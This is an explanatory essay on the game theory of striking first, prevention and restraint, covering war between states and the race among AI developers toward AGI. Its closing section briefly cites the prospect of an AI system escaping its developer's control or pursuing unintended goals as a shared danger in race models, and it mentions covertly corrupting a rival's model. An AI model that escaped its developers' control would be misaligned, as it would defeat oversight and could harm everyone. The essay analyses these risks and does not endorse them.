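# Pre-emption and restraint in competition between states and between AI developers

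## What striking first and holding back mean

When a state or company sees a rival gaining on it, it has to decide whether to act first or hold back. Most research on that decision concerns war. Much of it grew out of the summer of 1914, when the European powers went to war within weeks of an assassination, and the Cold War, when American strategists worried about a Soviet surprise attack on their bombers. More recently the question has come up about artificial intelligence, because companies and governments are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

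In the simplest case, a head of government learns that a rival state, roughly as strong as her own today, will be much stronger in two years. She can attack while she still has a decent chance of winning, race by spending heavily on her own forces or laboratories, bargain by offering the rival something in return for limits on its growth, or wait to see whether the danger is real. The head of an AI developer (a company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems) who expects a competitor to reach AGI first has much the same options, though attack is mostly ruled out. Restraint means being able to attack, race or exploit an advantage and choosing not to, so a state without missiles cannot show restraint in using them.

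### Pre-emption, prevention and early release

A pre-emptive attack is one made because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, though no attack by the rival is imminent. Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, fits that description. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2006), a study for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes the pre-emptor, who wants to strike first rather than second, from the preventer, who wants to fight sooner rather than later.

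A developer that deploys pre-emptively brings forward its own release and does not attack its competitor. For example, it might plan to test a new model until June but release it in March because it expects a competitor to launch in April. Any harm comes from the testing it skipped.

Much writing on AI calls all of this "pre-emption", a habit older than the AI debate. The 2002 National Security Strategy of the United States used the word for strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, and Washington and London then described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emption. Under the older definitions, it was a preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on AI far more capable than humans, also uses the term loosely. It calls a strike meant to halt a rival's AI project a "preemptive attack", even though a rival who is training a model may have no plan to attack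 anyone. Military usage can be stricter. The Royal Australian Air Force calls a strike preventive if it aims to keep an adversary from acquiring a capability, and pre-emptive if it responds to an obvious threat of attack.

International law generally accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones, so a preventive attacker loses more diplomatic standing. A state considering pre-emption has hours or days to decide and mostly needs to know what the enemy intends, while a state considering prevention has to forecast what the enemy will be able to do years from now. Some cases have features of both. At Osirak the Iraqi threat was distant, but Israeli leaders thought they would soon lose the chance to remove it, so they made a preventive decision under the time pressure of a pre-emptive one.

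### From export bans to war

Attack also covers several ways of holding back a rival's AI programme, listed below roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Means | What it does to the rival | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Export denial | Keeps chips, tools or investment from it | States can ban the trade; a company can refuse to sell its own goods and lobby for a ban |
| Espionage | Copies its work, or reveals how far along it is | States do it routinely; a company that steals trade secrets commits a crime in most countries |
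| Covert sabotage | Damages equipment or corrupts a model without showing who did it | States; a company only as a crime |
| Cyberattack | Disables computers, networks or power supply | States; a company only as a crime |
| Bombing | Destroys data centres, chip factories or power stations | States only |
| War | Defeats or occupies the country | States only |

States already use the first rung. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical technology from strategic competitors, and that China and the European Union have launched similar measures. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote *Striking First*, covers the higher rungs in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage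 and colleagues, 2025). He uses "preventive attack" only for armed force and related means such as cyberattack, not for the tools of normal peaceful competition, so preventive attacks in his sense start at about the third rung. He adds in a footnote that AI companies might also attack their commercial rivals.

The order of severity is only rough. A cyberattack that blacks out a city does more harm than a bomb on an empty building, and assassination, which Mueller also lists, is hard to place. Mueller separately considers how easily the victim can tell who did it. Sabotage may leave much more doubt about this than a missile strike, so the victim may not know whom to punish, which makes sabotage harder to deter. Deterrence means keeping another party from acting by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences.

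### When acting now beats waiting

The usual way to compare acting with waiting is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. The leader should act now if doing so has a higher expected value than waiting.

Write S for the worth of striking now, D for the worth of being attacked later on the rival's terms, P for the worth of continued peace, and q for the probability that the rival will attack if left alone. Striking is better when

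S > qD + (1 − q)P, which is the same as q > (P − S) / (P − D).

Suppose peace is worth 0 and being attacked later is worth −100. A successful strike is worth −20, because it still kills people and damages goodwill, and a failed one is worth −100. If the strike has a 75 percent chance of success, S is −40, and the leader should strike once she thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely. If the chance of success is only 25 percent, S falls to −80, and the threshold rises to 80 percent.

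*Striking First* organises the problem around two of these quantities, the probability q and the first-strike advantage, S minus D, which is how much better off a party is if it strikes first than if the other side strikes it. The study notes that with a 50-50 threat, a strike is as likely to make things worse as better. That is correct, but the decision also depends on how much better or worse, as the study acknowledges in a footnote. In the first example above, a 50-50 threat is enough to justify striking. If angry allies and a hostile world leave the attacker another 20 points worse off, the threshold rises to 60 percent and a 50-50 threat is no longer enough. Israel made a similar calculation in October 1973, when it expected the political damage from striking Egypt first to outweigh a considerable military advantage, and it did not strike first.

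Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, proposed that a state's preventive motive grows with how fast it is declining, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win now with acceptable losses. But a state so superior that victory is nearly certain usually faces no pressing threat, so it has less reason to attack. Speed matters because a slow decline leaves time for remedies such as new allies or industrial renewal. Levy argued that when that time runs out, the situation comes to resemble pre-emption and the incentive to attack rises.

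All of this depends on how well one side can observe the other. German leaders in 1914 thought that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, but they overestimated its growth. AI progress may be even harder to judge from outside. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic that a rival would notice a growing lead. It argues that if AI takes months or years to pass from roughly human to far superhuman ability, China would probably have time to see an American lead coming and respond, though a sudden jump could catch it by surprise. These claims are compatible, because a government might see that a rival is pulling ahead without knowing how long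 it can safely wait to act.

Better spying won't remove all doubt about a rival's intentions, because sometimes the rival has not yet decided what it will do with its new strength. That is a fairly strong reason to wait, since a leader can't take back a strike but can often still strike later if she waits, though the reason weakens as the time left to strike runs out.

A state that waits can still prepare. Under RAND's "AGI Rideout" proposal, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would raise D, its payoff if attacked, and so reduce the gain from striking first. Bargaining would often be less wasteful than any of these options, but a rival that expects to be much stronger in two years has trouble credibly promising not to use that strength. The leader's own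 starting point matters too, since people who see themselves as losing ground may gamble more readily.

### Three games

The analysis so far treats q as a fixed probability, but the rival is also making a choice, which may depend on what it expects the first state to do. Game theory studies such situations. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may be bad for everyone.

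In the three tables below, each side either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is the rival's. Payoffs are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and only their order matters.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the original story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other betrays him.

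| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing gives the state 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives it 2 instead of 1. So it races, the rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't change this, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

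The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint can now be stable, although only one pair of payoffs has changed places. If both sides hold back, neither gains by racing, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium because neither side gains by stopping alone. Fear undermines restraint, because a state may race if it worries that its rival will, and its preparations then give the rival the same worry. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

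In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the crash is the worst outcome for both sides, so if one races, the other does best to yield. Leaving aside random choice, the stable outcomes are the two in which one side races and the other yields. Each side therefore gains by being the first to commit to racing, visibly and irreversibly, but if both commit, the result is disastrous for both.

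In a model by Abraham and colleagues, whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous haste is. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If one accelerates alone, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and their payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt if it is smaller than c.

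Say A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, so that the edge from racing alone is worth 20. With c at 10, mutual restraint gives each country 60, but racing against a restrained rival gives 70. With c at 30, racing against a restrained rival gives only 50, so restraint can hold. Even then, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. That fraction is the racing edge divided by the shared loss c, or 20 over 30, so the more dangerous both sides believe racing to be, the less trust they need.

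The model assumes that the two countries have the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, and in practice they may not. If one puts c at 10 and the other at 30, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, does best to race as well. The model also rules out a game of chicken, because once one country accelerates, both bear c in full and the other has nothing to gain by holding back. That assumption is doubtful if two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one.

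Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the players meet repeatedly with no known last round, and care enough about the future, each can hold back under the threat that the other will race from then on if it cheats. If they know which round is last, the threat fails. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both cheat then. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so both cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. Developers make many decisions over the years, which gives some hope for restraint. But Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, and a side that thinks the next round may be the last has less reason to fear later punishment.

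## Game theory of attack and deterrence between states

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The fear that undermines restraint in a stag hunt can also start a war that neither side wants when each must choose between peace and a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, studied this problem at RAND. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear the other's fear, even if both were rational and understood their predicament.

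Suppose two nuclear states each choose between striking and waiting, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The payoffs below are made up for illustration and are the same for both sides.

| Outcome for one side | Forces that a first strike can destroy | Second-strike forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes, the rival waits | −40 | −90 |
| It waits, the rival strikes | −100 | −100 |
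| Both strike | −70 | −95 |
| It should strike if it puts the chance of attack above | 0.57 | 0.95 |

If forces are vulnerable and the rival strikes with probability r, the expected value of striking is −40(1 − r) − 70r and that of waiting is −100r. Striking is better once r passes 4/7, or about 0.57. This threshold is higher than the 40 percent in the earlier example because a strike here achieves less if the rival is attacking too.

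A leader with a threshold of 0.57, who would strike only if she saw at least a 57 percent chance of attack, can still be led to strike by thinking about her rival's fears. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is bent on attack, a 20 percent chance that he is nervous and would strike if he saw a 15 percent chance of attack, a 25 percent chance that he would strike at 35 percent, and a 35 percent chance that he is as calm as she is. Suppose also that both sides believe this about each other, and know it. A nervous leader faces at least a 20 percent chance of attack, so he strikes, which raises the chance to 40 percent. That is enough for a leader whose threshold is 35 percent, and the chance rises to 65 percent. Now the calm leader should strike as well, although nothing has happened except that both sides have thought the matter through. If the nervous leader were calm instead,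 the process would stop at 20 percent.

False alarms are dangerous for a similar reason. If a warning system detects 95 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet periods, a leader who thought an attack 10 percent likely before the alarm should think it about 68 percent likely afterwards. That is enough to make her strike if her forces are vulnerable.

A second-strike force is one that would survive an attack and could still retaliate, such as missiles in underground silos or on submarines. The victim of an attack still gets −100, but the attacker now suffers nearly as much, so the first-strike advantage falls from 60 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 0.95. The leader with the 68 percent alarm should therefore wait. Strategists call this stable deterrence, because a scare no longer gives either side a good reason to attack. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief,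 and War* that forces able to survive also help protect against pre-emptive attacks and attacks set off by false alarms. Some danger remains, because a leader who is certain of an attack still does slightly better by striking too, getting −95 instead of −100.

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, a 1960 book that includes the RAND paper as a chapter, pointed out that fear of surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament case for lower limits on missiles. Suppose ten surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and a first strike destroys 80 percent of the victim's missiles. If a treaty allows each side 20 missiles, only 4 survive, which may not be enough to deter. If it allows 100, 20 survive. The higher limit makes war less likely but more destructive if it comes, so it isn't obviously better. Either way, the two enemies share an interest in getting the number right.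 Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, argued that military cooperation with a potential enemy could improve a country's own military position.

The same payoffs help explain the security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950 and Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. Suppose a state with second-strike forces buys missiles accurate enough to destroy its rival's silos, only to limit the damage it would suffer in a war. It would now suffer less if it struck first, so its threshold for doing so falls. The rival can see the missiles but not the motive, so it raises its estimate of r and puts its forces on higher alert, which gives the first state more to fear than before. A submarine that is hard to find causes less of this problem because it protects its owner's ability to retaliate without threatening the rival's. The dilemma is therefore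 worst when the weapons a state needs for protection are also good for a first strike.

### When more weapons make peace less stable

Most people agree that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct fighting between the superpowers, and that semi-automatic rifles have made Africa's civil wars worse. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, working paper 2008, journal article 2010) offers a model that could explain both.

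In their model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack each other. Both benefit in every period of peace, and an attack by either side ends the peace permanently. Each group has two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, compared with lasting peace. The pre-emptive motive is what it would gain by attacking at the same time as an aggressive opponent, compared with waiting and being attacked.

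If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, whether peace can last depends only on the predatory motive. More weapons on both sides then always help keep the peace, because they increase the attacker's losses even when an attack succeeds. If each group instead has its own slightly different estimate of the value of peace, neither can be completely sure what the other will do, and both motives matter. Peace between groups of equal strength can then last only if the two motives add up to less than zero, even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate.

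With the vulnerable forces in the table, the predatory motive is −40 and the pre-emptive motive is 30, since −70 is 30 better than −100. The sum is −10, so peace survives, but narrowly. Now give both sides more destructive weapons, so that striking first is worth −45, a simultaneous strike −80 and waiting while the rival strikes −140. Every kind of war is worse than before. Yet the pre-emptive motive has doubled to 60, the sum is now +15, and peace breaks down. In Schelling's terms, the threshold has dropped from 0.57 to 0.43. (For two equal sides, the sum is negative exactly when the threshold is above one half.)

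New weapons strengthen the motive to pre-empt when they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that this is a particular danger with weapons that bring a sudden jump in destructive power, because the victim suffers the jump before the attacker does. Once weapons are so destructive that any war would ruin everyone, it hardly matters who strikes first, and the motive to pre-empt is at its smallest. An arms build-up in their model can therefore make peace less stable before making it more stable.

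Unequal strength can also discourage pre-emption, because a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker group gains little by launching one. But the weaker group must still be able to do enough damage to make conquest unattractive. This qualifies the common view that a balance of power is safest.

In the model, outside peacekeepers can also make peace more stable even if they would arrive late. They would shorten the long conflict whose prospect deters an attacker, but they would also reduce what a victim stands to lose, and so the incentive to strike first. Which effect is larger depends on the course of the war. Late peacekeepers make peace more stable if the victim's position keeps getting worse relative to the attacker's, but if the victim can soon hit back effectively, peacekeepers who come too late make it less stable.

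Even purely defensive weapons can make a state's neighbours less secure. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that such weapons limit the possibility of retaliation. A well-defended state has less to fear if it attacks, so its neighbours may reasonably object to its defences.

The analysis so far takes the stock of weapons as given, but in an arms race the problem is the decision to acquire new ones. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled that decision in 2004, with two countries choosing simultaneously whether to arm. Nearly every type of leader most prefers that neither side arm, but would arm if the other side did. A few types would arm regardless, and neither country knows which type it faces. Under certain conditions, fear of these few types spreads through all the others, much as it spread from the nervous leader above, and an arms race is certain.

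But if leaders who would arm regardless are rare enough, letting the two sides talk first creates another equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. This may seem odd, because what the two sides say doesn't directly affect their payoffs and nobody enforces it. A leader who plans to arm also wants the other side not to arm, so he has a reason to sound friendly. The result shows that talk can work but doesn't guarantee it, because there is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

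Baliga and Sjöström's later article, *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), finds that aggression provokes aggression, as in a stag hunt, if the losses from conflict are fairly small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise aggression makes the other side more likely to back down, as in chicken, so fear isn't always the main problem. Building up forces to look tough may therefore provoke a rival in the first case but deter it in the second.

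### Why states fight when a deal exists

None of the models so far lets the two sides bargain, which is a large omission because governments negotiate constantly and war destroys some of what they are fighting over. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the main puzzle about war is why two sides that know fighting will bring losses don't avoid them by agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

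In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer to war any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

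Even when one side is much stronger, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war, so unequal strength affects who gets what but doesn't by itself explain why anyone fights. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning the $100, war would be worth $70 to A and −$10 to B, and both would do better with a settlement that gave A $80 and B $20.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that each side would win, even if neither knows it. The leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And it must be possible to divide the prize, or to compensate whoever goes without it. He thought these assumptions were modest, though he allowed that Hitler might have been an exception to the second.

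This undercuts several familiar explanations of war. No world government exists to stop states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose something so wasteful. The security dilemma is also an incomplete explanation. If a state foresees that buying missiles will provoke an attack, it could offer a deal instead. If it doesn't foresee this, one has to explain why it didn't learn of the danger through diplomacy. Fearon accepts that the dilemma can produce arms races, but says that explaining war takes a further argument.

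One such argument is that each side knows things that the other doesn't. If both states in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. They could try to share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide its strength for use in battle. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't have proved them without revealing its plan of attack.

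Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two states can be uncertain about each other and still make a deal, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) objected that some wars begin or continue after most of the uncertainty has gone. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler because it was more confident that it understood him. In long civil wars, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination after a few years, yet they keep fighting.

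### Promises that a stronger state would break

A commitment problem can still prevent a deal even if both sides know everything about each other. Both would prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly is dead and can't punish the betrayal.

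States can be in this position if striking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Each side then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to have no reason to attack, which is impossible because the shares would add up to more than the whole. If each side lost 0.25 by fighting, each would need only 0.45 and peace would be possible. The first case is harsher than Schelling's problem, where waiting was the best reply to a rival who waited, because at least one side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages had made war more likely in a few cases, but not usually by making attack the best choice whatever the rival did.

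The effect of an "offensive advantage" also depends on what the term means. An advantage that lets attackers win more often can create this commitment problem. But a technology may instead make total victory and total defeat both more likely than a stalemate, and states that care mostly about survival might then become more cautious.

The commitment problem also explains preventive war. A rising state that is still weak has strong reason to offer its rival concessions, so the rival's expectation of decline isn't enough to cause war. War can result because some of those concessions have to come later, when the rising state will be strong enough to refuse to make them.

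Suppose two states have one unit to divide now and another later, and the winner of a war keeps both. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 later, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state's expected payoff from fighting now is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

The rising state can offer at most the whole first unit now. Later, it could win a war with probability 0.7, which would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to it. It therefore won't honour any deal that leaves it with less than 0.6 of the second unit. The declining state can get at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from peace, which is less than it expects from war now, so it attacks.

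Both states would be better off if the rising state could commit now to how the second unit will be divided. War now would give the rising state only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it could guarantee the declining state 0.6 of the second unit, it would keep 0.4 and the declining state would get 1.6 in total. But both states know that the rising state will demand at least 0.6 for itself once it is strong, so the declining state has no reason to believe the guarantee.

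A smaller decline can prevent war. If the declining state would still win with probability 0.5 later, the rising state could get only 0.4 by fighting then, which leaves up to 0.6 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.6 to the declining state, so it does not attack. It breaks even when its later chance of winning is 0.4. Greater losses from war can also keep the peace. In the original example, raising each side's loss to 0.2 makes fighting worth 1.4 to the declining state and peace worth up to 1.5.

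Powell's general condition for bargaining over many periods is that war follows if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both sides care a great deal about the future, the rising state's chance of winning must jump by more than 25 percentage points in one period to meet this condition. A rise of 50 points all at once would bring war, but the same rise in five steps of 10 points would not, because the rising state could make concessions at each step. This supports Levy's claim that the speed of decline matters as well as its size.

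Powell's main contribution was to show that several apparently different causes of war work this way. A state that gives up the chance to strike first hands that chance to its rival, which suddenly shifts power. Giving up a strategically important place such as the Golan Heights can have the same effect, because it weakens the state in the next round of bargaining. The weaker side can keep giving ground without a war if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, but a single mountain pass that changes the balance a great deal may be worth fighting for. With the same costs of war as above, the pass would have to shift the odds by at least 25 points to make war certain.

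Powell also disagreed with Fearon about things that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon had treated these as a separate possible cause of war, though a rare one. Powell replied that two states could always draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so this is a commitment problem too.

The basic model treats each state as one decision-maker and assumes that both sides agree on the odds and see the shift coming. Powell relaxed the first assumption in a separate example, in which a faction in power may prefer war to a reasonable settlement if victory would help it stay in office, even though the settlement would be better for the country as a whole. His main model also treats deterrence as free. In practice, a state may have to pay for large forces every year to keep a rival from attacking.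 Suppose a country worth 100 a year spends 30 of that on deterrence, leaving it 70. A war that it has a 90 percent chance of winning, and that destroys a fifth of its wealth, would be worth 72 a year (0.9 × 80, counting defeat as zero). The country might therefore attack a rival that it could have deterred indefinitely. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or into some kind of dictatorship.

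### When the rival can hide its build-up

In the two-period example, the rising state grows stronger whether or not it chooses to, as it might through economic growth. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which is a choice. A state that expects to be attacked for arming may choose not to.

They find that peace prevails if everyone can see the investment. We can see why with the numbers from the two-period example, now assuming that the rival becomes stronger only if it arms and that in peacetime each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning. If the rival doesn't arm, it gets 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in all. If it arms openly, the other state attacks at once, and war leaves the rival with 0.3. The rival therefore does better not to arm, and the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the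 peace.

This breaks down if the rival can arm in secret. A rival that arms unnoticed gets 0.2 now and 0.7 later, or 0.9 in all, so it is tempted to finish its arsenal before the other state finds out. The other state knows this. Attacking now is worth 1.5 to it, compared with 1.6 for peace with an unarmed rival and 1.1 for peace with one that is secretly arming, so it should attack if it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is above 20 percent. If that estimate is accurate and it attacks on suspicions only just above 20 percent, nearly four out of five of its wars will be against states that weren't arming.

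The threat of preventive war deters a state from arming only if the other side can tell whether it is arming. A state that expects an attack either way gains nothing by holding back. By Debs and Monteiro's argument, a state that isn't arming therefore has good reason to welcome inspectors, though less so if the inspectors might also reveal where to bomb, or if the state wants its enemies to think it stronger than it is.

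## Game theory of the race to build advanced AI

Most of the wars in the models above have a winner and a loser, but every competitor in a race to build advanced AI could lose, because a system that escapes its developer's control might ruin that developer and its rivals. Researchers who model the race disagree about whether this shared danger makes competitors more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

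*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) presents an early model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

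A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, so a team with e equal to 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping, but if μ is small, skimping can easily win it.

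The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other. The formulas in the report give these risks of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

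In the first row, a team that knows nothing about either side's capability would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point if it cut its safety by one point. That gain is no larger than the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, so both teams stay fully safe. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts its precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If both teams know everything, the leader has to set its safety low enough to stay ahead even if the runner-up drops its precautions altogether. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead therefore sets its safety at 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

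Ignorance is the safest condition in this model, but developers could hardly choose to be ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That view was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, because developers can now test one another's released models.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

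A low e can also describe teams that think a disaster would be far worse than losing. With e at 0.1, a rival's success is worth 0.9 to a team. The team therefore loses 0.9 if a disaster replaces that success, nine times the 0.1 it loses by coming second. For two fully informed teams with μ at 1, the risk of disaster then falls from 67 percent to about 10 percent. A large enough danger does restrain these teams, because each team's precautions determine how dangerous its own AI would be.

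Restraint is easier still if a disaster harms only the player that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes this assumption in another model of the race, in which a player that ignores safety moves faster but may lose everything it has gained. The later models mostly drop this assumption, which makes the problem harder.

### When restraint pays

In the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can sustain restraint if the shared danger of haste is larger than the advantage a country gains by racing alone. Their longer version adds the profits countries earn from ordinary progress before AGI arrives.

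Suppose the edge from racing alone is 20 and c is 10, so that the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In every round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 5. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. With these numbers, restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given round. Above that, the expected benefit of continued restraint is too small to outweigh the gain from accelerating first.

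Abraham and colleagues hold this chance fixed but acknowledge it may change as technology advances. If it rises, an agreement that works today could fail when AGI seems close.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both assumptions are true, a race brings a serious danger of war between great powers, alongside the dangers of losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. They add that racing makes opponents more likely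 to race, an effect most simple models leave out because each side chooses without seeing the other's move.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's one-shot game, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though they would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might bring), repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Repeated play can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but not in Root's, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

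In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out how dangerous superintelligence would have to be before self-interest would lead a state to stop racing to build it. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C to both. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, and if it paused there is none. Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty.

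For two states of equal strength, the formulas in their appendix give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | A state pauses if its rival pauses once C passes | A state pauses even if its rival races once C passes |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

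In the first row, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Someone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would probably put the ratio far above 8.9.

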